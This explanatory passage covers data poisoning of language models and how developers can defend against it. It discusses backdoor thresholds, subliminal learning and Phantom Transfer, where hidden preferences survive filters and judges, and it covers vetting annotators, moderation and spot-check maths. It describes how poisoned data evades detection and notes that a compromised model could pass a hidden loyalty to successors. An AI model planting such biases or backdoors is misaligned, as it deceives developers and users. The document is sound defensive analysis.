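The filter removes more than a thousand good documents for each planted one, so its F1 score is about 0.002 even though it catches nearly all the planted documents. F1 scores therefore can't be compared directly between datasets with different shares of bad items. If the best filter from the crowdsourcing study kept its recall and false rejection rate on this dataset, it would remove about 3.4 million good documents and catch only 97 planted ones.

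Losing 260,000 documents out of 260 million would hardly affect the model, so a developer could delete everything the filter flags without looking at it. Finding out whether an attack took place is harder. Reading the flagged documents at one a minute would take more than two working years. Counting them wouldn't help either, because the count would vary by several hundred between similar clean datasets by chance alone, enough to hide 248 planted documents. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

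Even a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned data may not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that, with such a filter on a dataset of 100 trillion tokens, an attacker could still create a simple backdoor by planting 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. The estimate assumes that the number of poisoned tokens needed stays constant even in a dataset that large.

### Preferences that no reader can see

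The planted text in the cases so far contained something that a better filter might detect. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which examining the text doesn't seem to help at all.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it about its favourite animal. The student sometimes named the teacher's animal, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

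This effect generally requires the student and teacher to start from the same base model. It almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. A likely explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it generates, and training on those numbers pushes a nearly identical model towards the same preference.

Nief and colleagues found that the training method also matters. The effect appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a smaller set of added ones. It was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters, weaker with very few or very many, and disappeared when the team trained the whole model. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the team left out the opening instructions used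 in the student model's training.

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably. But Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies to those results.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect between different models by using ordinary text instead of numbers. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer general requests briefly. They discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target. Another model then checked each remaining answer three times, and they discarded the answer if any check found the slightest sign of approval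 of the target. The remaining data looked like short, useful answers, such as one defining an API as "a software intermediary".

Students trained on these answers often named the target when asked for their favourite leader, country or similar, while students trained on clean answers almost never did. The effect can pass between models from different companies, as it did from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its strength is hard to predict. When the target was Reagan, Qwen3 named him in 96% of answers, Llama 3.1 in 74% and Gemma 4 in 6%.

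Draganov and colleagues then tried to clean the data by giving a judge model a full description of the attack, including the target and examples of what to look for. The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. One answer it removed from the pro-British set mentioned "bin liners". The same kind of judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the method wasn't simply too weak. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the data.

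| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Filtered by the informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The team calls even the best of these reductions marginal. That seems fair for the judge, but paraphrasing cut the rate by at least half for three of the four targets. A clear preference remained in each case. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the apparent rise for the United Kingdom may be partly due to chance.

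A classifier trained on real examples of the poison did little better. It sorted answers into five categories, clean text and the four targets, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack but not the other three. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models associate the same subtle habits of wording with the same subjects, which would explain why the effect passes between model families and survives paraphrasing.

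Phantom Transfer also has limits. The main experiments used datasets in which every answer was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with twice as many of each. An attacker would therefore need to supply a large part of the fine-tuning set, whereas a small fixed number of examples can be enough for a simple backdoor. Open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, transferred the preference much better than requests with few possible answers. The team tested only preferences in short answers, not behaviour such as writing insecure code. They thought the examples looked harmless, but didn't formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern.

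### Deciding which models may write training data

If nothing in the text reveals the problem, a developer has to control where the text comes from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example. They also advise extra scrutiny of text from the model being trained, because subliminal learning works best between models that share a base model. Phantom Transfer suggests that generating the text with a model from a different family isn't enough protection.

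The model's name isn't enough either, because in both experiments the teacher's preference came from an instruction that didn't appear in the data. The same model without that instruction produced the clean answers that Draganov and colleagues used for comparison. A useful record would therefore include the model's exact version, its full instructions and who ran it. A developer that buys synthetic data would have to get this information from the supplier and trust that it was true.

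The developer can also limit how much text comes from any one model. If a single model writes every fine-tuning answer, a hidden preference in that model affects the whole set. Splitting the work equally among five independently run models would reduce the affected share to 20%. This should weaken Phantom Transfer, which depends on the share of poisoned data, but the models would need separate instructions and preferably separate operators. Splitting the work would help much less against a backdoor that needs only a few dozen examples.

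These restrictions should also cover models that rewrite web pages, because the text they write ends up in the training data. Models that grade or filter text influence what the trained model learns by selecting which text to keep, even though they add no text of their own. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a hidden loyalty to its successors through synthetic data.

Testing the trained model can catch some of what filters miss. When Draganov and colleagues asked models with a general pro-Reagan bias simple questions about preferences, a judge model flagged something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on a version that showed its preference only after a trigger.

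A list of approved models is much shorter than a list of approved documents, so it takes relatively little work to maintain. But it covers only text that the developer generates or buys. A web crawl also collects chatbot answers that people have published without saying which model wrote them. The share requirement offers some protection, because text written under one hidden instruction is unlikely to make up a large part of a whole crawl. It could make up much more of a small collection on a narrow subject or in a language with few web pages.

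## Limiting contribution to vetted people

Poisoned examples can look like ordinary, competent work, which makes them hard for filters to detect. A developer can instead limit who may write the examples, but this is practical only for small datasets, mainly fine-tuning and preference data. The developer also has to verify each contributor's identity, check that they can do the task, and keep checking their work after accepting them.

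### Employees and small screened teams

The tightest restriction is to accept work only from employees. The data company Databricks did this in 2023 for its model Dolly 2.0. It invited staff to write requests and answers in eight categories and told them not to take information from any website except Wikipedia. The fine-tuning set had more than 15,000 records, according to VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0*. Willison says in *Free Dolly* that 5,000 employees helped, which comes to about three records each.

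An employer knows its staff by name and can dismiss anyone who sabotages the work. But Databricks chose these contributors by employment rather than by a writing test, and 5,000 people is a lot to trust. By Souly and colleagues' equation, about 32 poisoned examples would create a backdoor in a dataset of this size, and eleven employees could supply them by writing three each.

OpenAI used a much smaller group for InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human answers and rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive requests, for which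 the researchers wanted a score of roughly 6 out of 7 or higher, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers used these cut-offs as a guide but made the final choice subjectively. They then trained the contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

In a team of only 40 people, a researcher has a fair chance of noticing when someone's work changes, but each person also supplies a large share of the data. The team wrote answers to about 13,000 requests, more than 300 per person on average, so any one member could have supplied ten times the number of poisoned examples needed according to the equation.

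### Experts hired through a vendor

Developers now buy much of this work from companies that recruit specialists such as lawyers, programmers and scientists. One of the largest, Mercor, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Applicants first take a video interview with an AI system, which assesses the technical depth of their answers and the pace of their speech. Some applicants with doctorates say they don't understand why they were rejected and others were accepted.

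*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows one former journalist through the process. After the interview, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people writing requests, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers called the customer only "the client", so she never learned whose model she was training.

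The developer in this arrangement may not know who its contributors are either. It relies on the vendor to check them, and the vendor has an incentive to fill large projects quickly.

### Open platforms with entry tests

Crowd-work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk let large numbers of people sign up and choose small paid tasks. Whoever posts a task can restrict it to workers with a good record. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), researchers accepted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had at least 99% of their work approved. Applicants then compared pairs of model answers in ten test examples, and the researchers kept those who agreed with their in-house annotators more than 85% of the time.

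On a ten-question test, a worker must score at least nine to pass. Someone who guessed between the two answers at random would pass about 1% of the time. But ten questions are too few to measure a good worker accurately, so someone who would agree with the in-house annotators on 90% of all examples would fail about a quarter of the time.

An entry test can't detect people who stop trying after they pass, so some developers mix questions with known answers into the paid work. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) gave each worker 15 real questions and 3 screening questions in the same format. One asked how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". Chatbots were known for getting this wrong, so the question may also have caught some people who were using one.

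If careless workers get each screening question right half the time, one in eight will pass all three. With ten screening questions, only about one in a thousand would pass, but 40% of the questions would produce no new data. More screening questions also wouldn't help against deliberate poisoning, because a person who wants to stay on the project can answer all of them well and poison the other 15 answers.

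### When vetting failed

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an investigation that the business magazine Inc. published in June 2025, based on internal documents about Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale AI was supposed to staff the programme with experts in relevant fields, but contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text written by chatbots, and many of them got paid anyway. A former manager said that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether workers had them, and that another team once moved 800 spammers into the manager's group. Some people the company removed came back by disguising their location.

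Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed clear safeguards that detected and removed spam before anything reached customers. Its claim about the safeguards could be true even if the accounts of spam are accurate, because the documents mostly concern what workers submitted rather than what Google received. However, the former manager said there weren't enough people to track down the spammers. Finding out how much spam got through would require counting it in the delivered data.

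The company's response also excluded honest people. Its memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This might have reduced spam, but it would also have excluded every honest worker in those countries.

Hiring qualified people doesn't guarantee that they do the work. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a polemical commentary by Casilli, cites an investigation by Africa Uncensored which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while lower-paid workers kept doing the tasks.

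An identity check can verify an account's owner while someone else does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook and WhatsApp buying, selling and renting accounts on Outlier, which Scale AI owns, and similar platforms. To open an account, a worker supplies a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Pay depends on the worker's country, so someone in Kenya can earn far more through an account registered in Canada or Italy. One man said the Canadian owner of an account he used gave him half the earnings.

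People make these arrangements mostly for the wages, not to poison data, but the person writing the training data may not be the one whose documents the platform checked. The claims come from anonymous traders, some of whom cheated each other as well as the platforms. One seller took $100 from a reporter for an account listed at $70, then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires everyone to pass identity verification, looks for suspicious behaviour and investigates flagged accounts. There is some evidence that these checks work. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't tell how it had found them.

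Mercor has faced similar suspicions. *Skandal u srcu AI revolucije*, a 2026 report in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, cites former employees who suspected that people linked to North Korea had used false identities to join its projects. Several people apparently coordinated during some candidates' video interviews. After the company tightened its checks, suspicious applications reportedly declined but didn't stop. These claims are secondhand and include no evidence that the workers tampered with training data.

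### Workers who use chatbots

Annotators can also pass every identity check and then have a chatbot do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts soon after ChatGPT became popular. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and new ones from ChatGPT, then applied it to 46 submissions. It labelled between 33% and 46% of them as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The sample was small, and summarising is an especially easy task to hand to a chatbot.

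A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prevent this. In July 2023, the researchers divided 720 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, into nine groups. They asked some groups not to use chatbots, and some saw the abstract as an image or couldn't copy and paste.

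| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked directly not to use chatbots | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers not to use a chatbot and adding an obstacle, such as disabling copy and paste, together cut the estimated share of machine-written summaries by almost half. But disabling copy and paste removes one of the best clues for catching people who still use a chatbot. Also, among people who wrote their own summaries, those who had been asked not to use a chatbot included less of the essential information. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it.

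These obstacles may be weaker now that chatbots can read images. The best recent measurement comes from workers' chat histories, so it doesn't depend on detecting machine-written text. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly. They matched the histories to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over time, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission.

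This helps explain why other estimates look so much higher. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. That is the share of people who had ever done so, and most of them may have done it rarely. Other high figures come from single tasks that suit a chatbot. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), one laboratory reports signs of language model use in up to 45% of submissions.

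The 1% figure may still be too low for training data. Sehgal and colleagues studied research tasks, measured only ChatGPT use although many of these workers used other AI services, and found more AI use on longer and better-paid tasks. Writing training examples can take hours and pay more than $45 an hour, so workers are probably more tempted to use AI for it.

The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI assistance, and leaving them out reduced the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. But the usual record of approved work wouldn't identify them, because researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of unassisted ones. They even paid for all 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI. A rule that requires 99% approval would let almost all of these workers in. More than half of the assisted submissions also involved ratings, choices or exact answers.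 Prolific's detector for machine-written text covers only open-ended questions, so it doesn't cover the choices that make up most preference data.

The same thing happens in commercial training work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises the report, some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Under the guidelines, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers also mustn't tell workers what made them suspicious, which protects the method but makes it harder for a wrongly accused worker to respond.

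One contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. No AI detector would catch that, but comparing the contractor's choices with other people's on the same examples probably would, if the company paid to have enough examples rated more than once.

### Software posing as a worker

An AI agent (a program that can operate a web browser) can complete a whole task without a person. Many surveys contain attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Westwood in which a fairly simple agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. These checks were designed to catch people who weren't reading the questions, and an agent does read them.

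Researchers disagree about how common such agents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found signs of agents in 11% to 16% of those on MTurk but 1% or less on every other platform. Even the ones on MTurk looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and failing one doesn't prove that someone is an agent. People in a supervised room probably pay more attention than people at home, so the rate of false alarms online could be well above 2.4%.

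The first study's lead author, who works for Prolific, told Retraction Watch that the company's checker had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*). With samples of this size, the checker's true recall could still be about 98% and its false rejection rate about 2%.

Newer checks use tasks that people find easy and agents find hard. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of agents passed a video-based check. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 people solved a visual puzzle, taking about 11 seconds on average.

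If 1% of 1,000 respondents are agents, the video check removes about 8 of the 10 agents and about 20 people. If 13% are agents, as on MTurk, it removes about 108 agents and 17 people. Such checks may become less reliable as agents improve. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. Each agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. They recommend combining several checks with stronger identity verification. These measures don't stop a real person from consulting a chatbot in another window.

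### Limits on each person

A developer can also limit how much any one person contributes. If each account may add at most c items and an attacker needs n in the dataset, the number of accounts required is:

accounts = n / c, rounded up

With a limit of 25 items per account, an attacker who needs 250 items in the dataset must have ten accounts. If review stops 90% of the attacker's items, the attacker must submit 2,500 and needs 100 accounts. The table leaves out review and shows how many contributors the developer would need for a set of 10,000 examples under the same limit.

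| Limit per account | Accounts to supply 30 items | Accounts to supply 250 items | People needed for 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 84 | 3,334 |
| 25 | 2 | 10 | 400 |
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 50 |

About 30 examples can be enough to poison a fine-tuning set, so an attacker would need only two accounts to get around a limit of 25 examples per person. A much lower limit would give real protection, but the developer would have to recruit thousands of people and could check each one less carefully. Even with a limit of 25, a team of 40 could produce only 1,000 examples, so small teams depend instead on knowing their members and reading their work.

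The calculation assumes that each account belongs to a different person, but someone with Sybil accounts gets a separate allowance for each. The seller who cheated AlgorithmWatch's reporter asked for $150 in total. If real accounts cost that much, ten would cost $1,500. Another trader claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work every day. Doubling the price of a convincing false identity would double the cost of an attack. Halving the limit would do the same, but the developer would then need twice as many honest contributors.

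Some of InstructGPT's training requests came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI used at most 200 from each user ID, partly to ensure variety. The appendix to the InstructGPT report describes the limit as roughly 200 per organisation, which would be harder to evade because opening extra accounts within a company wouldn't raise the total.

### What restriction costs

A small group can't represent everyone who will use the model. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. The dataset was more than 96% English. OpenAI published these details for InstructGPT, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no such information for GPT-4.

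Screening may narrow the group further. Both OpenAI and the backtranslation team chose people who agreed with the researchers' own judgements. This removes careless workers, but on questions of taste or politics it can also remove people with reasonable but different views. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training on human feedback, warns that unclear instructions can also introduce a systematic bias, which the model then learns. It notes that current models tend to reflect Western views more closely than others.

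A model can also pick up the personal habits of its annotators. When one person writes several hundred answers, that person's favourite phrases and assumptions recur throughout them. If the same person also writes the test questions, the model may score well by imitating that person. OpenAI guarded against this by hiring a second group, who had produced none of the training data, to judge the finished model. Annotators' use of chatbots makes the problem worse. In the 2023 Prolific study, machine-written summaries scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for human ones.

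Strict vetting also requires a lot of personal information, which hackers can steal. Mercor disclosed in March 2026 that hackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source program it used. According to Futurism, contractors claim in lawsuits that the breach could have exposed Social Security numbers and addresses. The Next Web (2026) describes a suit claiming that the breach affected more than 40,000 people. Details like these could help someone else pass an identity check, so a breach at one vendor might weaken the controls at others.

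*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class-action suits by late April. In excerpts reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the plaintiffs also accuse the company of monitoring contractors' computers, sharing that data with clients and using recorded interviews to train models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes an earlier problem with openly editable project documents at Scale AI.

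Working conditions can affect the data too. The former journalist at Mercor lost her first project days after starting, without warning. Another contractor told bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Workers under that pressure have more reason to rush or use a chatbot. Better pay and steadier work might improve the data, though higher pay also attracts more people with false accounts.

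### The case for open contribution

Supporters of open contribution can argue that developers should judge the work itself rather than vet the people who do it. InstructGPT provides some evidence for this. A second group of contractors from the same suppliers didn't take the screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. Screening evidently wasn't necessary for consistent judgements. But people can agree on a bad answer, and OpenAI had screened partly for sensitivity to different groups' views, which might produce more disagreement.

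LIMA selected most of its examples from public sites where almost anyone could write. Volunteers can also review one another's work, which costs the developer less than hiring experts. Both approaches depend on reviewers who can recognise a bad example.

Evidence from survey platforms supports some control over who can join. The ten-platform study found better human data on platforms that recruit and manage their own members than on marketplaces that pass along respondents from many suppliers. That difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot use. The managed platforms charged more per response but cost the least per response of acceptable quality.

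## Human review and moderator approval before inclusion

A dataset that accepts work from almost anyone depends on reviewers, who can read every item before it is included if the dataset is small. OpenAssistant, an open project that collected conversations for fine-tuning chatbots in 2023, worked this way. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, all but 8,576 of them written by people, and 461,292 quality ratings.

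### How OpenAssistant accepted a message

Volunteers wrote the conversations one message at a time, playing either the user or the assistant. Several people could reply to the same message, so each conversation grew into a tree of alternative replies to one opening request.

Three other volunteers reviewed each opening request before anyone could answer it. They marked whether it was spam or broke a rule, for example by containing hate speech, sexual content or personal information. They also rated qualities such as politeness and creativity on five-point scales. LAION's *Guidelines* for the project define spam as text that has nothing to do with the conversation. A fluent, relevant falsehood isn't spam by this definition, so reviewers had to catch it when they judged quality. Under the guidelines, reviewers were to research whether a reply was accurate and skip it if they couldn't tell.

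A request needed a score of 0.6 to continue. If this score was the share of reviewers who accepted the request, two of the three had to accept it. Accepted requests then entered a lottery, because far more people wanted to write opening requests than answers. Of the 66,497 trees in the dataset, 52,159 were single requests still waiting in that lottery.

Volunteers wrote replies to each request the lottery picked. Each reply also went to three reviewers, with the same 0.6 threshold, and other volunteers ranked the competing replies. The team changed some settings during the project, and these were the ones in use when it wrote its report.

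Volunteers could also flag messages outside these reviews. The software deleted any reply with more than four red flags, and it stopped a conversation if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages. Messages that reviewers marked as breaking a rule went to human moderators, who could delete one message or everything a user had written. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they received. Kilcher and colleagues say the ranking helped a few moderators keep up with a much larger number of users.

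The red-flag rule saves moderators' time, but it could let five people, or one person with five accounts, remove an honest reply. Deleting a message also deletes every reply beneath it, so a mistaken deletion near the top of a tree can remove many other messages.

Volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks. About a quarter involved writing messages, and nearly all the rest were labelling and ranking. A project that copies this design therefore needs about three times as many checking tasks as writing tasks.

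### What the moderation removed

The team examined 74,781 messages in five languages, leaving out unfinished conversations. Reviewers and moderators had deleted 3,422 of them, or 4.6%. Some of the deleted messages were harmless replies to someone else's badly written message. Others had factual errors or poor grammar.

The team then ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for several kinds of offensive content, on both groups.

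| Average score | Deleted messages | Retained messages |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.97% | 0.57% |
| Attack on an identity | 0.65% | 0.12% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.18% |

Kilcher and colleagues take this as evidence that the moderation worked. The deleted messages were worse on average, but that doesn't give the reviewers' recall, the share of bad messages they caught. There were 21 times as many retained messages as deleted ones, so even a low average score among the retained messages could mean that many bad ones got through. If each score were the probability that a message is sexually explicit, about 48 of the deleted messages and 126 of the retained ones would be explicit. This estimate probably makes the moderation look worse than it was, because tiny scores on thousands of harmless messages add up. To measure recall properly, someone would have to read a sample of the retained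 messages.

Some volunteers broke the rules by pasting in answers from ChatGPT. The team banned those it caught and deleted their work. It also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but this would only catch text that volunteers had pasted without checking. The team says some machine-written text probably remains.

The paper also warns that unsafe content may remain in the dataset, and recommends using its models only for academic research. A small number of very active users wrote much of the dataset. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26. The survey reached people through the project's chat server, so it probably overrepresents the most active contributors. If the reviewers resemble the writers, they may not notice assumptions that both groups share.

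### Two matching votes in Common Voice

Common Voice is a collection of recorded speech run by Mozilla. Volunteers record themselves reading a sentence, and other volunteers listen and vote on whether the recording matches the text. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Common Voice* that a recording is approved or rejected once two votes match, so none needs more than three listeners. Only approved recordings go into the official sets for training and testing. The early voting software had bugs, but the project publishes each recording's vote counts for and against, so a developer can apply a stricter rule.

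Reviewing can fall far behind recording. By 2019, volunteers had approved 2,019 of the 2,508 hours collected. But they had reviewed only 56 hours, or 14%, of the Bengali collection described in *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022). The Bengali team checked 720 random recordings and found faults in about 8%, mostly muffled sound. A developer who used all the recordings would have seven times as much speech as one who used only the reviewed ones, and might reasonably accept that many faults.

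Voters who are asked only whether a recording matches its text can also answer correctly and still approve the wrong material. In *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 1,174 approved sentences that Common Voice had labelled as Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian. They found that 8.1% were in the other standard, Bokmål, and another 13.7% mixed the two. In several languages, they also found many near-identical sentences that seemed to come from a template. A voter who hears one recording at a time may never notice the repetition. Two out of three reviewers must approve each sentence that volunteers submit to Common Voice, but Lau and colleagues argue that this review needs clearer rules and stronger checks.

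A project can test its reviewers by including recordings with known answers. *Speech-MASSIVE* (2024) describes a speech dataset whose makers gave each paid reviewer four such recordings, two with the right text and two with the wrong text. They kept a reviewer's work only if all four answers were correct. Someone who approved everything would always fail, and someone who guessed would pass one time in 16. But a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would also fail about a third of the time.

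### How much three votes catch

Suppose three people review each item independently. Each of them flags 80% of bad items and, by mistake, 5% of good ones. If p is the chance that one reviewer flags an item, the chance that at least two of the three do so is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For a bad item, p is 0.8 and the result is 89.6%. For a good item, p is 0.05 and the result is 0.7%. The last column of the table shows the results when one reviewer is dishonest and approves every bad item.

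| Rule for rejecting an item | Bad items caught | Good items rejected | Bad items caught with one dishonest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Two of three flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% | 64% |
| Any of three flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% | 96% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 submissions are bad. A single reviewer catches 16 of them and rejects 49 good ones. The two-flag rule catches 18 and rejects only 7 good ones. The one-flag rule catches nearly all 20 but also rejects 140 good submissions, which would discourage many volunteers.

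Common Voice stops after two matching votes, which gives the same result as always collecting three, because a third vote couldn't change the decision. With these error rates, a good item would need 2.1 votes on average, so the project would save almost a third of its reviewers' time.

The one-flag rule makes it hard for a dishonest reviewer to let bad items in, but it also lets that reviewer reject any good item alone. Under the two-flag rule, a reviewer who flags everything raises the share of good items rejected from 0.7% to about 10%. Random assignment makes both kinds of abuse harder. If 1% of reviewers are dishonest and software assigns items at random, about 3% of items will have a dishonest reviewer. An attacker who can choose which items to review, or who has many accounts, could succeed much more often.

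These figures also depend on reviewers making different mistakes. If all three miss the same 20% of bad items, every rule in the table catches 80%, and the two extra reviews add nothing. In practice, reviewers probably share only some of their blind spots. If 10% of bad items look fine to everybody and each reviewer still catches 80% overall, the two-flag rule would catch about 87% of bad items. The one-flag rule would catch about 90% instead of 99.2%, a twelvefold increase in the number of bad items that get through. Adding more reviewers couldn't raise the catch rate above 90%, because nobody recognises the rest.

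### Approving a task without reading every example

Reviewers of larger collections often approve items in groups. Super-NaturalInstructions is a fine-tuning collection of 1,616 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or sorting reviews by opinion. Each task has a written instruction and, on average, 3,106 examples of an input with acceptable outputs. The collection's 88 contributors submitted tasks on GitHub, where others could comment on them and request changes (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, 2022).

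When a contributor submitted a task, a program checked it for missing fields, duplicate examples and badly unbalanced answers. One or two other experts then reviewed the instruction and asked for changes until an ordinary speaker of the language could understand and follow it. This usually took four to six rounds over several days. Crowd workers later commented on the instructions for the English tasks, but the team skipped this step for other languages because good workers were hard to find.

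The review was careful, but it mostly covered the instructions, which average 57 words. Approving a task's instructions also let in about 3,100 examples that reviewers weren't asked to check individually. About 30 poisoned examples can create a backdoor when the fine-tuning set is small, and that many would be about 1% of a single task's examples.

*Donkii* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) compared the first uploaded version of each task with its later version. The outputs had changed in 455 of the 1,613 tasks the team could download. For 17 of these 455 tasks, three expert annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error. Review therefore corrected some serious mistakes, but most of the changes weren't clear corrections of this kind. The comparison doesn't measure how many mistakes remain, because the team looked for errors only in examples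 that had been changed.

A developer could also make review easier by using fewer examples. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used 64 per task because the original team had found little further benefit from using more. At 64 per task, the whole collection would have about 103,000 examples instead of 5 million, and one person reading one a minute could finish in less than a year.

Test sets are smaller, so reviewers can check them much more thoroughly. *SkillsBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, accepted 87 of the 400 tasks submitted by 142 contributors. A program first confirmed that each task's sample solution worked and screened the instructions for machine-written text. Maintainers then checked whether the task was realistic and hard to cheat on. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual coding test, had four layers of review and rejected about 25% of tasks. Its reviewers rejected a task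 only if they couldn't repair it with reasonable effort, so its rejection rate isn't directly comparable with that of *SkillsBench*. Neither rate shows how many faulty tasks the reviewers missed.

### How much a spot check finds

Reading a random sample is cheaper than reading everything. If b of the N items in a dataset are bad and someone reads n of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one bad item is approximately:

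1 − (1 − b/N)^n

| Items in the dataset | Bad items | Items read | Chance of meeting a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 million | 250 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 250 | 120 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 120 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 95% |

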